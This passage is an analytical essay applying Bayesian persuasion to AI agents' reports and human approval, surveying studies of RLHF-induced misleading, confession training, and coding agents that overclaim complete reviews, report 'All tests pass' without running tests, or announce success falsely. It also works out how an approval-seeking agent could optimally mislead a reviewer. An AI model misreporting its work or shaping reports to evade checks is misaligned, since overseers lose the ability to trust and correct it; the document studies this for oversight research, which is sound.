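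A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph shows the best rule. It rises in a straight line from 0 at the left edge to 1 at a probability of 0.8, then runs flat. This is the concave envelope, and its height at 0.7 is 0.875. The sloping part ends at probabilities of 0 and 0.8, which are the posteriors the agent should produce. At 0.9, the string lies on the graph, so no rule can improve on saying nothing about routine actions.

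The envelope is useful even if no one can commit to anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender facing a rational receiver can't do better than the envelope in any other communication game with the same payoffs. So if an agent wins approval for more than 87.5% of unusual actions, its reviewer is making a mistake.

### Does training count as commitment?

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is a fair approximation, such as a school publishing its grading policy or medical researchers registering a trial before enrolling anyone. In these settings, outsiders can see the rule and have some way of telling whether the sender followed it.

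A trained model meets part of this description. Its developer fixes the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before deployment. From then on, the same input always gives each possible summary the same probability. A human prosecutor can abandon his rule once he knows the facts, but a model's weights already determine how it responds on discovering that its action is harmful.

But the reviewer also has to know the rule, and developers don't publish how often a model recommends harmful actions. If she is only guessing, the rule can change without her reacting. Suppose reviewers habitually approve whatever the agent recommends, and the developer trains the next version on their approvals. Recommending all harmful actions instead of 7/12 of them raises the approval rate from 87.5% to 100%, so training favors that change. The reviewers' average drops from 0 to −0.5 until they notice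 and stop approving, which returns both sides to cheap talk. Commitment works only if the rule comes first and reviewers adapt to it, but retraining on approvals adapts the rule to the reviewers' habits.

The rule may also change with the context. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed six models from 2024 and 2025 to read fifty files one at a time, then checked the log of tool calls. With a plain request, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it would follow the procedure and then did not. When the request also prohibited reading the files in batches, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of sessions. The weights were the same under both requests, so this is still a fixed rule, but it depends on details of wording that no reviewer would think to track. What she learns about a model's reliability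 in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces a rule but follows it only with some known probability, and otherwise sends whatever message suits it. In the approval game, such an agent can make up for its unreliability by announcing a stricter rule. If it follows the rule three quarters of the time, it should announce one under which it recommends 4/9 of harmful actions, which brings the overall share of harmful actions it recommends back to 7/12. This works until the probability falls to 5/12, where the rule has to be completely honest. Below that, the reviewer stops believing any recommendation, and the agent's approval rate drops from 87.5% to 0. The reviewer gets 0 at every level of reliability.

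The reviewer can gain from the agent's unreliability if she can respond in more than two ways. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a firm can make a large investment, a small one or none, and a government commissions a report on the economy to encourage it to invest. When everyone knows the report is free of interference, the government chooses a vague one, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, no better than without a report. When there is a one-third chance of interference, only a fully honest report is convincing enough to bring in a large investment, so the government commissions one and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Some distrust can therefore make a sender more informative, but slightly more distrust than this makes the report useless.

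### What repeated dealings can replace

A reviewer who can't see the agent's rule can still count its recommendations. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping how often each message is sent the same. They prove that every rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, as with an agent whose payoff depends only on approval. If the reviewer will accept the agent's recommendations as long as they cover exactly 87.5% of proposals, the agent gets the same number of approvals whichever proposals it recommends.

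The same reasoning supports full honesty. A reviewer who knows that 30% of unusual actions are harmful could insist that the agent flag exactly 30% of them. If the agent flags the worst ones first, she would average close to 0.7 over a long series. Her average is lower in short series because the number of harmful actions varies by chance. She averages 0.42 if the agent must flag three in every ten, and about 0.61 if it must flag thirty in every hundred.

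The weakness of fixing the number of approvals is that it only makes the agent indifferent. The agent gains nothing by lying or by flagging the right actions, so a slight preference either way decides the outcome. Lin and Liu give an example of each. A car dealer earns the same from any sale but would rather be left with good cars than bad ones, so he swaps the labels, buyers learn nothing, and no cars sell. A school wants all its students hired but values placing a strong student more than placing a weak one, so it doesn't want to swap the labels. An agent is like the dealer if refusals hurt it more when the action is harmful, perhaps because it has no safe way to finish the task. It is like the school if it slightly prefers to get its safe actions approved.

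Publishing counts of recommendations seems to have changed how people behave in practice. In 2002, a self-regulating body of the American securities industry made brokerages publish the share of their recommendations in each category. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, cite studies finding that the share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42%, and that prices responded more strongly to the remaining "buy" recommendations.

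Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows that a receiver can enforce such a quota over time even if the sender never learns her decisions. The reviewer counts the agent's messages in long blocks, and once the agent has used up its recommendations for a block, she treats any further ones as warnings. An agent that cares only about approval can then get its full commitment payoff. This result depends on allowing players to forgo very small gains, because a reviewer near the end of a block may have to reject an action she believes is safe. Jain notes that earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, which used a stricter equilibrium concept, found that repetition doesn't help such an agent at all.

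A reviewer who eventually learns which actions were harmful can do more than count. Best and Quigley study a sender whose only reason to be honest is that people will ignore it for a while if they catch it lying. Applied to unusual actions, a lie gains the agent one approval. If reviewers detect harm with probability *d*, then being ignored must cost the agent 1/*d* to deter lying. But reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. If they wrongly judge a safe action harmful with probability 1 − *d*, an honest agent averages

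0.7 × [1 − (1 − *d*)/*d*].

This is 0.7 with perfect detection and about 0.62 with 90% accuracy. The reviewer averages the same amounts because she gets 0 in periods when she ignores the agent.

This is better for her than commitment would be. Under the agent's best committed rule, it lies about 58% of its harmful actions, but here the punishment cancels out whatever each lie gains. The agent can't average more than 0.7, so it has no reason to prefer the dishonest rule. (It has no positive reason to prefer honesty either.)

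A coarser record, such as a star rating, can leave the reviewer better or worse off than the full history would. According to the version of *Persuasion for the long run* published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, summary statistics of past accuracy can support any communication that the agent prefers to cheap talk, without wasteful punishment. That includes full honesty when detection is imperfect, but also the agent's best committed rule, which gives the reviewer a payoff of 0.

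Reviewers also learn nothing from a record of outcomes if harm stays hidden. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) finds that receivers never turn away from the sender's best rule when the action the sender wants doesn't reveal the truth. The damage from an approved command that deletes the live database is obvious at once, but an exposed login token may go unnoticed for months. Agents also need a reason to care about later approvals, and if they carry nothing between sessions, training would have to supply it.

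An agent that can test in private can do without commitment, even in a single encounter. In Arieli and Stewart (2025), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender runs an experiment as many times as it can, then discloses one genuine result. The receiver doesn't know how many times it ran. Suppose our agent can run a test either once or three times, with equal odds, and reports a pass if it gets one. Every safe action passes. If harmful actions pass 39% of the time on each run, the agent can show a pass for about 58% of them overall, so it again wins approval for 87.5% of its proposals. The reviewer allows for the hidden repetition, which forces the agent to use a stricter test, but she still gets 0.

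### Reports on many facts at once

A summary usually covers several facts, and the reviewer may use each one separately. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a person can learn in this setting from an AI that has committed to the reporting rule that is best for itself. The world consists of *n* bits, all of which the AI sees. The person guesses each bit and scores a point for every correct guess, while the AI scores a point for every guess of 1. For example, the bits could represent *n* components of a project, where 1 means that a component works and the AI wants the person to believe that as many as possible do.

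Let *R*₀ be the person's expected score from her prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI, her score is at most

(*n* + *R*₀)/2.

This is halfway between her unaided score and a perfect score. If she could get 7 out of 10 from her prior, the AI's report can raise her average to 8.5 at most. She can guess the more likely value of each bit, so her unaided score is always at least *n*/2, and the report can multiply it by at most 3/2.

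The proof starts from a trade-off between the person's score and the AI's. The person gets a point for each correct guess, and the AI gets a point for each guess of 1. Together they can get at most 2 points on a bit that is 1 and at most 1 point on a bit that is 0. Their combined score therefore can't exceed *n* plus the expected number of 1s, and beyond a certain level, any gain for the AI lowers the person's score.

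The next step is to find a simple rule that guarantees the AI a good score. Under this rule, the AI draws a decoy at random from the same prior as the true state and sends both without saying which is which. Wherever either has a 1, the person thinks a 1 is at least as likely as a 0, so they guess 1. The AI's best rule must do at least as well as this one, which leaves the person with no more than the bound.

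If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit as a separate persuasion problem and leave her indifferent every time, as in the approval game. She gains little if the bits are nearly independent. For example, if each combination of ten bits has at least 95% of the probability it would have under independence, the report adds at most half a correct guess to her score.

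Correlation helps the reviewer because a single message has to cover every bit, so the AI can't adjust her belief about each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example where her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the messages leaves her certain of four of the six bits. The true limit is between 1.26 and 1.5, but no one yet knows exactly where.

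The word "guarantees" in the paper's title could mislead, because the bound is a ceiling on how much the report can help. The only floor is *R*₀, and that requires a person who knows the AI's rule and reasons correctly about it. Someone who takes the report at face value could do worse. The model also counts every wrong guess as equally bad, whereas our reviewer loses four times as much from a wrong approval as she gains from a right one. It assumes an AI that knows everything and a person who can't check anything. (Competition between several committed senders is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

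### Where a wish for approval would come from

None of these models explains why an agent would seek approval. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate an AI model's outputs and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that score higher. If the raters can't see everything the model did, training rewards whatever looks good to them.

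Two papers from 2024 made this argument before agents were common. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang and colleagues, proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF leads a model to make its performance look better than it is when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, a model hides the error messages from a software installation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, tested the idea on people who had three to ten minutes to judge an answer. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about a long text and 18.3% on programming problems. Those models are now old, and their raters judged finished answers instead of an agent's account of its actions.

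More recently, Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model directly on persuasion. They had one language model argue for a claim while another, the receiver, gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The larger models were clearly more persuasive. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by 1.27 points on average, compared with 0.42 for a small Llama model. A single message had much less effect, and even DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by only 0.23 points.

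Cheng and You then trained a Llama model with just 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for shifting the receiver's opinion. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive with receivers it hadn't met in training, going from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one of them. A reward for winning people over evidently teaches something general, even to a small model, although here every receiver was itself a language model. (Forty-five people judged a sample of the receiver's decisions, and found its changes of opinion broadly reasonable.)

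Cheng and You interpret these results through Bayesian persuasion, but their setup fits that model only loosely. The sender writes its message after seeing the facts and never announces a rule. It also argues for the same side whatever the facts are, so a rational receiver who knew this would have little reason to move toward that side on average. The receivers did move toward it, which suggests that the senders were exploiting their credulity. If so, a reviewer facing a model trained this way could do worse than the 0 she gets from a committed agent.

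Shin blames RLHF for the broken promises in the file-reading experiment. If the reward depends only on the text, a model that skips the procedure gets the same reward as one that follows it and writes the same text, so training doesn't favour following it. As evidence, Shin compares compliance across tasks. Models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, which produces the detailed text that raters like. When told to mask personal data before analysing it, they complied only 4% of the time, although no shortcut tool was available for that task.

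Shin calls the gap between promise and conduct "structurally inevitable", but the argument doesn't support a claim that strong. The theorem shows that a text-only reward doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, which doesn't mean that training will produce bad conduct. Only one of the experiments, a pilot of 24 sessions, varied training. In it, Shin fine-tuned two small models on demonstrations of the required behaviour. They then chose the right tools more often but were no better at completing the whole procedure. No experiment varied RLHF itself, so its role is an inference. Other causes clearly contribute. Taking away the tools for reading files in bulk raised compliance from 0% to about 75%, and a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it.

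The human evidence poorly fits Shin's further suggestion that the models' text works as an optimal persuasion signal. Nine people read only the text of 29 pairs of sessions, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Readers persuaded by the text should have believed those honest sessions too. Their failure looks more like the result of babbling, where true and false accounts read alike. Language models judging the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, while scoring from the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate.

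If the reward is the problem, a developer can change it by checking some summaries against the record and penalising false ones. As with the lying penalty discussed earlier, the expected penalty has to exceed the value of an approval. If the developer audits one summary in ten, each penalty must therefore exceed the value of ten approvals. The penalty would not apply to selective framing, which involves no false statement.

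### Rewarding an honest account separately

Another approach is to reward approval and honesty in separate texts. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes one way to do this. The model first gives its normal answer, which training scores in the usual way. When asked, it then writes a second report, the confession, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it followed each one. Another model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

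In the approval game's terms, the confession comes from a sender with no stake in the decision. If it never raises a false alarm, the share of harmful actions it exposes matters to the reviewer in the same way as the share of honest agents did under cheap talk. On unusual actions, the confession therefore helps her only if that share is above 5/12.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, not just its misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, and the model often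 confessed even without it.

A model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. An agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for its own and deletes it will report in good faith that it followed instructions. The method also assumes that admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn a good grade. This is plausible when the grader can find the fault in the record, but less plausible when a convincing denial would fool the grader too.

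The separation also has to continue after deployment. Once reviewers read confessions before approving an action, an honest confession can lead them to reject the action. If the developer then trains the next version of the agent on reviewers' approvals, the confession becomes another summary written to win approval. The developer can prevent this by continuing to grade confessions only for honesty, whatever the reviewers decide.

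## What agents' reports leave out and overstate

The earlier sections assumed an agent's goals and worked out from them what it would write. In 2026, several research groups compared what agents wrote with the record of what they did. Most of their data concern finished coding work. None of the studies covers permission prompts, and only those of pull requests cover proposals that still need approval.

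Omissions and overclaims need separate counts. An omission leaves out a relevant fact without stating anything false, while an overclaim states something that the agent's own record contradicts.

### Incomplete reviews reported as complete

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent reviews a folder of files and reports on it. The five tasks are writing a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files are short enough for each model to take in all at once, and nothing in the setup is broken, so an agent could do the whole review. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped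 its review, which gives it an obvious place to mention anything it left out.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, for 1,140 runs in total (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks). They used the log of tool calls to see which files each agent had read. A file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of runs.

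A language model then sorted the reports from these incomplete runs. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of them, didn't mention it in 27.5%, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the reports.

| Model | Runs covering every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap omitted | Incomplete runs: complete review claimed |
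|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
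| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The models' reports misled in very different ways. Grok-4.6's reports seldom contained a false claim, but two thirds of them didn't mention the gap. Every Claude Opus 5 report either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed that the model had read everything. A reviewer who checked every sentence against the log would catch Opus 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok's.

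A reader learns little about whether the agent covered every file from a report that mentions no gap. Based on these counts, she should put the probability of full coverage at 32% before reading the report. If agents that covered every file never report a gap, she should raise it to only 37% afterward. For GPT-5.6-luna, the probability rises from 22% to 23%. The best result is for Claude Fable 5, with a rise from 47% to 54%, still far below the 80% that the reviewer in the running example requires.

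Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Among agents that left a gap, those that didn't mention it missed 42.0%, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted it missed 76.8%, though their readers had a warning.

In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, secondary agents that take on parts of a task. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

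The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% and 80.4% therefore don't measure how often it happens in everyday work. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Four claims about 59 actions

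Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary work instead of a test, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions and 355,942 tool calls that developers recorded in their own projects. They matched each claim in an agent's final message to an action in the log, and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. They also tested how much a reader could recover from the report alone by giving it to a language model and asking for a list of the types of action the agent had taken. The lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

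Both figures depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim is "I updated all 39 files". An accurate list of four actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59. The results therefore show how short the reports are, but provide little evidence about whether the agents left out the right things.

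Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were true. Where simple matching rules couldn't settle a claim, they had a language model judge whether the log supported it, then checked 99 of these judgments by hand. The model and the human coder agreed on only 56% of them, not much better than chance. The model found support for 67% of these claims and the human for 36%. The researchers report that 35.3% of claims overall lacked support, but draw no conclusion from this figure. The true share is probably higher, because the model accepted far too many claims.

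In one claim that failed the hand check, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. In another, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but its log ended with a command that only displays the current status.

The study also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated beforehand. A reviewer who approved that plan will want to know whether the agent kept to it. When agents followed their plans, the reports resembled the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured resemblance. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. But many reports resembled the plan even when the agent had abandoned it, which the measure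 doesn't guarantee.

People also write incomplete summaries, so a human baseline is useful. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared samples from 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. Agents' commit messages were slightly more similar to the code than people's were (0.72 compared with 0.68), but their pull request descriptions were slightly less similar to the commit messages (0.86 compared with 0.88). These scores measure overlap in meaning and don't show whether a description is true, but they give no sign that agents' summaries are much less complete than people's.

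### Misreports that users noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early.

That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. The data leave out cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the problem herself without complaining. The share grew over time, but not by a statistically significant amount within either kind of session studied (code editor or command line). Overall, complaints per user message fell over the same period.

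Users seem to worry most about the failures they would find hardest to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of failure from Reddit, 10.3% of which described an agent misreporting what it had done. They sorted the reports into 23 kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users to rate five kinds each. The kinds rated more serious were generally also rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Misreported actions were among those rated both serious and hard to notice. Participants tended to say they would respond to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand.

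These ratings are partly guesses, because about half came from people who had never experienced the failure they rated. But if the participants are right, studies that rely on complaints miss many of the worst misreports.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined the complaints about reporting more closely. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the record supports, so some unfaithful claims may be true. They could classify 339 claims, a few of which fit more than one category.

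| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old version |

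Most of these reports described some real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. A reviewer who saw those results might reasonably have believed the rest of the report, but the tests didn't check which repository the changes went to.

Sorting out a challenged claim took another 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time on average. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The comparison doesn't separate annoyance at the false report from annoyance at the software still being broken.

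### Why 1.7% and 37% can both be right

To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and annotated one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers caution that these figures describe their sample, not the whole collection. They left some claims unresolved because the record was incomplete, and counted a report with unresolved claims as unfaithful only if they had judged another of its claims unfaithful.

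They used the same annotations to test a detector, which is the language model GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the four categories. It reads the report alongside the record of the work. On 2,356 claims, the detector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Macro-F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With the simple request, the model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful.

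One false alarm was over a report that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally does this, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Like any claim-by-claim check, the detector would also miss a failed test that a report left out.

Gong and colleagues found a much lower rate: 406 of their 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%, had a description that seriously mismatched the code. They scored each description automatically on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, this method detected 55% of the serious mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct.

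The figures differ mainly because the studies count different things. Gong and colleagues count a description only if it is badly wrong overall, and treat partly accurate descriptions as accurate. Yang and colleagues count a report if even one claim in it goes too far. If one claim in five is unfaithful and a report makes about six claims, a mostly accurate report can easily contain an unfaithful one. The missed cases can't explain the difference, since correcting for them would raise the lower figure only to between 2% and 3%.

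The two studies also test for different kinds of error. "This fixes the crash" would pass Gong and colleagues' test if the code change was of a suitable size and type, whether or not the crash was fixed. Yang and colleagues would compare the sentence with what the agent had run. Their data also differ. The pull requests come from popular projects. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to Pham and Ghaleb, who used the same collection. SWE-chat consists of later sessions, about four fifths of which used Claude Code.

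A reviewer could therefore find that descriptions of code changes are rarely absurd, yet a third of the reports she reads could still contain a sentence that misleads her.

Gong and colleagues classified mismatches between agents' pull request descriptions and their code changes by hand, including partial mismatches. Most commonly, the agent described changes it hadn't made (45.4%). In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. When accepted, those with serious mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

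Much of the gap in acceptance rates comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and reviewers accepted only eight of these. Without Copilot, reviewers accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 83% of the others. Some of Copilot's mismatches may have been unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer would reject an empty pull request regardless of its description. The association between mismatches and rejection remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the data can't show that reviewers rejected the pull requests because of their descriptions.

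### Compression, honest error or approval-seeking

An agent may leave something out of its report because the omission helps it win approval. More innocently, it may only be shortening its account, or it may be wrong about what it did. Each of these explanations predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the agent would leave out | What it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Good and bad news alike, and more of both after longer work | Very little, since a shortened true account is still true |
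| Honest error | Facts it failed to notice | Facts in both directions, mostly where the record is unclear or the gap is small |
| Approval-seeking | Mainly bad news | Facts in its own favor, even where the record is clear |

Reports on ordinary sessions leave out detail mostly because they are summaries, and nobody wants one that lists 59 actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that the share of actions a report mentions doesn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction. If agents were hiding their failures, one might expect reports on sessions that needed correction to leave out more.

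However, their detailed results show that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. They call this slight, which is fair for a measure of overall detail, but an agent that wanted to hide something would need to leave out only the one action that mattered. In a session with 59 actions, leaving out one more raises the omission rate by 1.7 points. So the difference is about what we would see if the agent in each of these sessions hid one damaging action, although it has many other possible explanations. The omission rate gives a file read the same weight as a deleted database, so we can't use it to distinguish selective framing from compression.

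Compression explains the OverclaimBench results less well. The agent was asked how it had scoped its review, and it could have answered briefly with "I did not open 12 of the files." An agent short of space might still omit that, but in more than half of the incomplete runs the agent wrote something false instead, which saves no space.

These agents probably did sometimes believe that they had read everything. An agent that hands part of a review to a subagent may pass on the subagent's account without checking it, and the Claude models gave misleading reports more often when they had to delegate. Many of Yang and colleagues' cases also look like honest overconfidence. In one, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the check had run.

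Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If these claims were honest mistakes, they should be more common among agents that had read nearly everything, because it is easier to overlook one file than most of a folder. The claims also contradicted the agents' own tool calls, which were part of the text they were working from.

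Approval-seeking fits this result better, but so does habit. A model that ends every review with "I reviewed all the files" would produce the same pattern without responding to its reader. Training that rewards reports of success could create such a habit, as discussed in the previous section. The difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem but little to the reviewer. In both cases the sentence appears whether or not it is true, so the reviewer learns nothing from it, as in a babbling equilibrium.

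The direction of the errors would be better evidence, but the available data on it are lopsided. Overstated success makes up 69.3% of the claims Yang and colleagues classified, but they chose cases in which a user had objected, and users seldom object when an agent has done more than it reported. OverclaimBench can't detect modest reports because it puts every run that covered all the files into one category, even if the agent wrote that it had skipped some. Some descriptions in Gong and colleagues' data leave out significant changes, but these omissions aren't clear evidence of modesty because they can also hide risks.

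Agents admitted that their review was incomplete in about a fifth of the cases where it was, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 41% of its own. An agent that cared only about approval would never admit this. In the cheap-talk model, honest agents began to help the reviewer with unusual actions only when they made up more than 42% of agents. If agents were as candid about harmful proposals as they are about unread files, most of these models would fall well short of that threshold, and Opus 5 would fall just short. They may not be equally candid, because admitting to an unread file may be easier or harder than admitting that an action could destroy someone's work.

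Present evidence suggests that most omissions come from shortening the record, but that false claims of completion are too frequent, and vary too little with the gap between the work reported and the work done, to be mainly honest error. Whether agents omit bad news to win approval is an open question. An experiment could test this by giving an agent the same record twice and changing only whether the reader can still refuse the action. If the agent left out more bad news when the reader could refuse, the omission would be strategic. None of these studies made that comparison. In most of the sessions they examined, the agent had already acted by the time anyone read its report.

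## How reviewers read summaries and when they check

A reviewer who doubts a summary can open the record, rerun the tests, read the diff or ask a colleague whose branch it is. Suppose such an inspection always reveals whether the action is safe and lowers her payoff by *c*.

Suppose that after reading the summary, the reviewer believes the action is safe with probability *μ*. Her average payoff is 5*μ* − 4 if she approves without inspecting and 0 if she rejects. If she inspects, it is *μ* − *c*, because she then approves only if the action is safe. Inspecting is better than rejecting when *μ* is above *c*, and better than approving without inspecting when *μ* is below 1 − *c*/4. With *c* = 0.2, she therefore rejects when *μ* is below 0.2, inspects when it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and approves without inspecting when it is 0.95 or above.

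### What the threat of a check does

In the earlier example, the agent committed to a reporting rule before it knew the facts, and its best rule for unusual actions left the reviewer's posterior at 0.8 after a recommendation. At 0.8 she would now inspect and catch every harmful action it recommended, so the agent has to raise her posterior to 0.95 to avoid a check. Since 70% of all proposals are safe, it can recommend at most 0.7/0.95, or about 73.7%, of proposals. That includes about 12% of the harmful actions, down from 58% under the earlier rule.

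The agent's approvals fall from 87.5% to 73.7%. The reviewer gets 0.75 on average from each approval, so her payoff rises from 0 to about 0.55. She never inspects anything, because the agent has made inspection not quite worthwhile for her.

Without a summary, she could inspect every unusual action and get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The summary raises this by only 0.05, to 0.55. It spares her the checking, but she has to accept a few harmful actions.

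| Cost of inspection | Posterior that avoids a check | Agent's chance of approval | Reviewer's payoff | Reviewer's payoff with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The threat of inspection also works for routine actions if the inspection cost is low. Routine actions are safe with probability 0.9. At a cost of 0.2, the reviewer approves actions unread only if that probability is at least 0.95, so she would inspect every routine action if the agent recommended them all. The agent avoids this by flagging about half of the harmful ones, which raises her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.71. If the cost is above 0.4, she approves routine actions unread and the agent has no reason to flag any.

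Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, proved a general version of the result that the receiver never inspects. The sender can tell her at the outset whatever she would have gone on to learn, so it loses nothing by leaving her no reason to look further. The receiver's ability to learn more limits the sender, and with two states and two decisions it never hurts her. Their proof assumes that she can acquire as much or as little information as she likes, and they note that the result can fail when she can only acquire it through a fixed test at a fixed cost.

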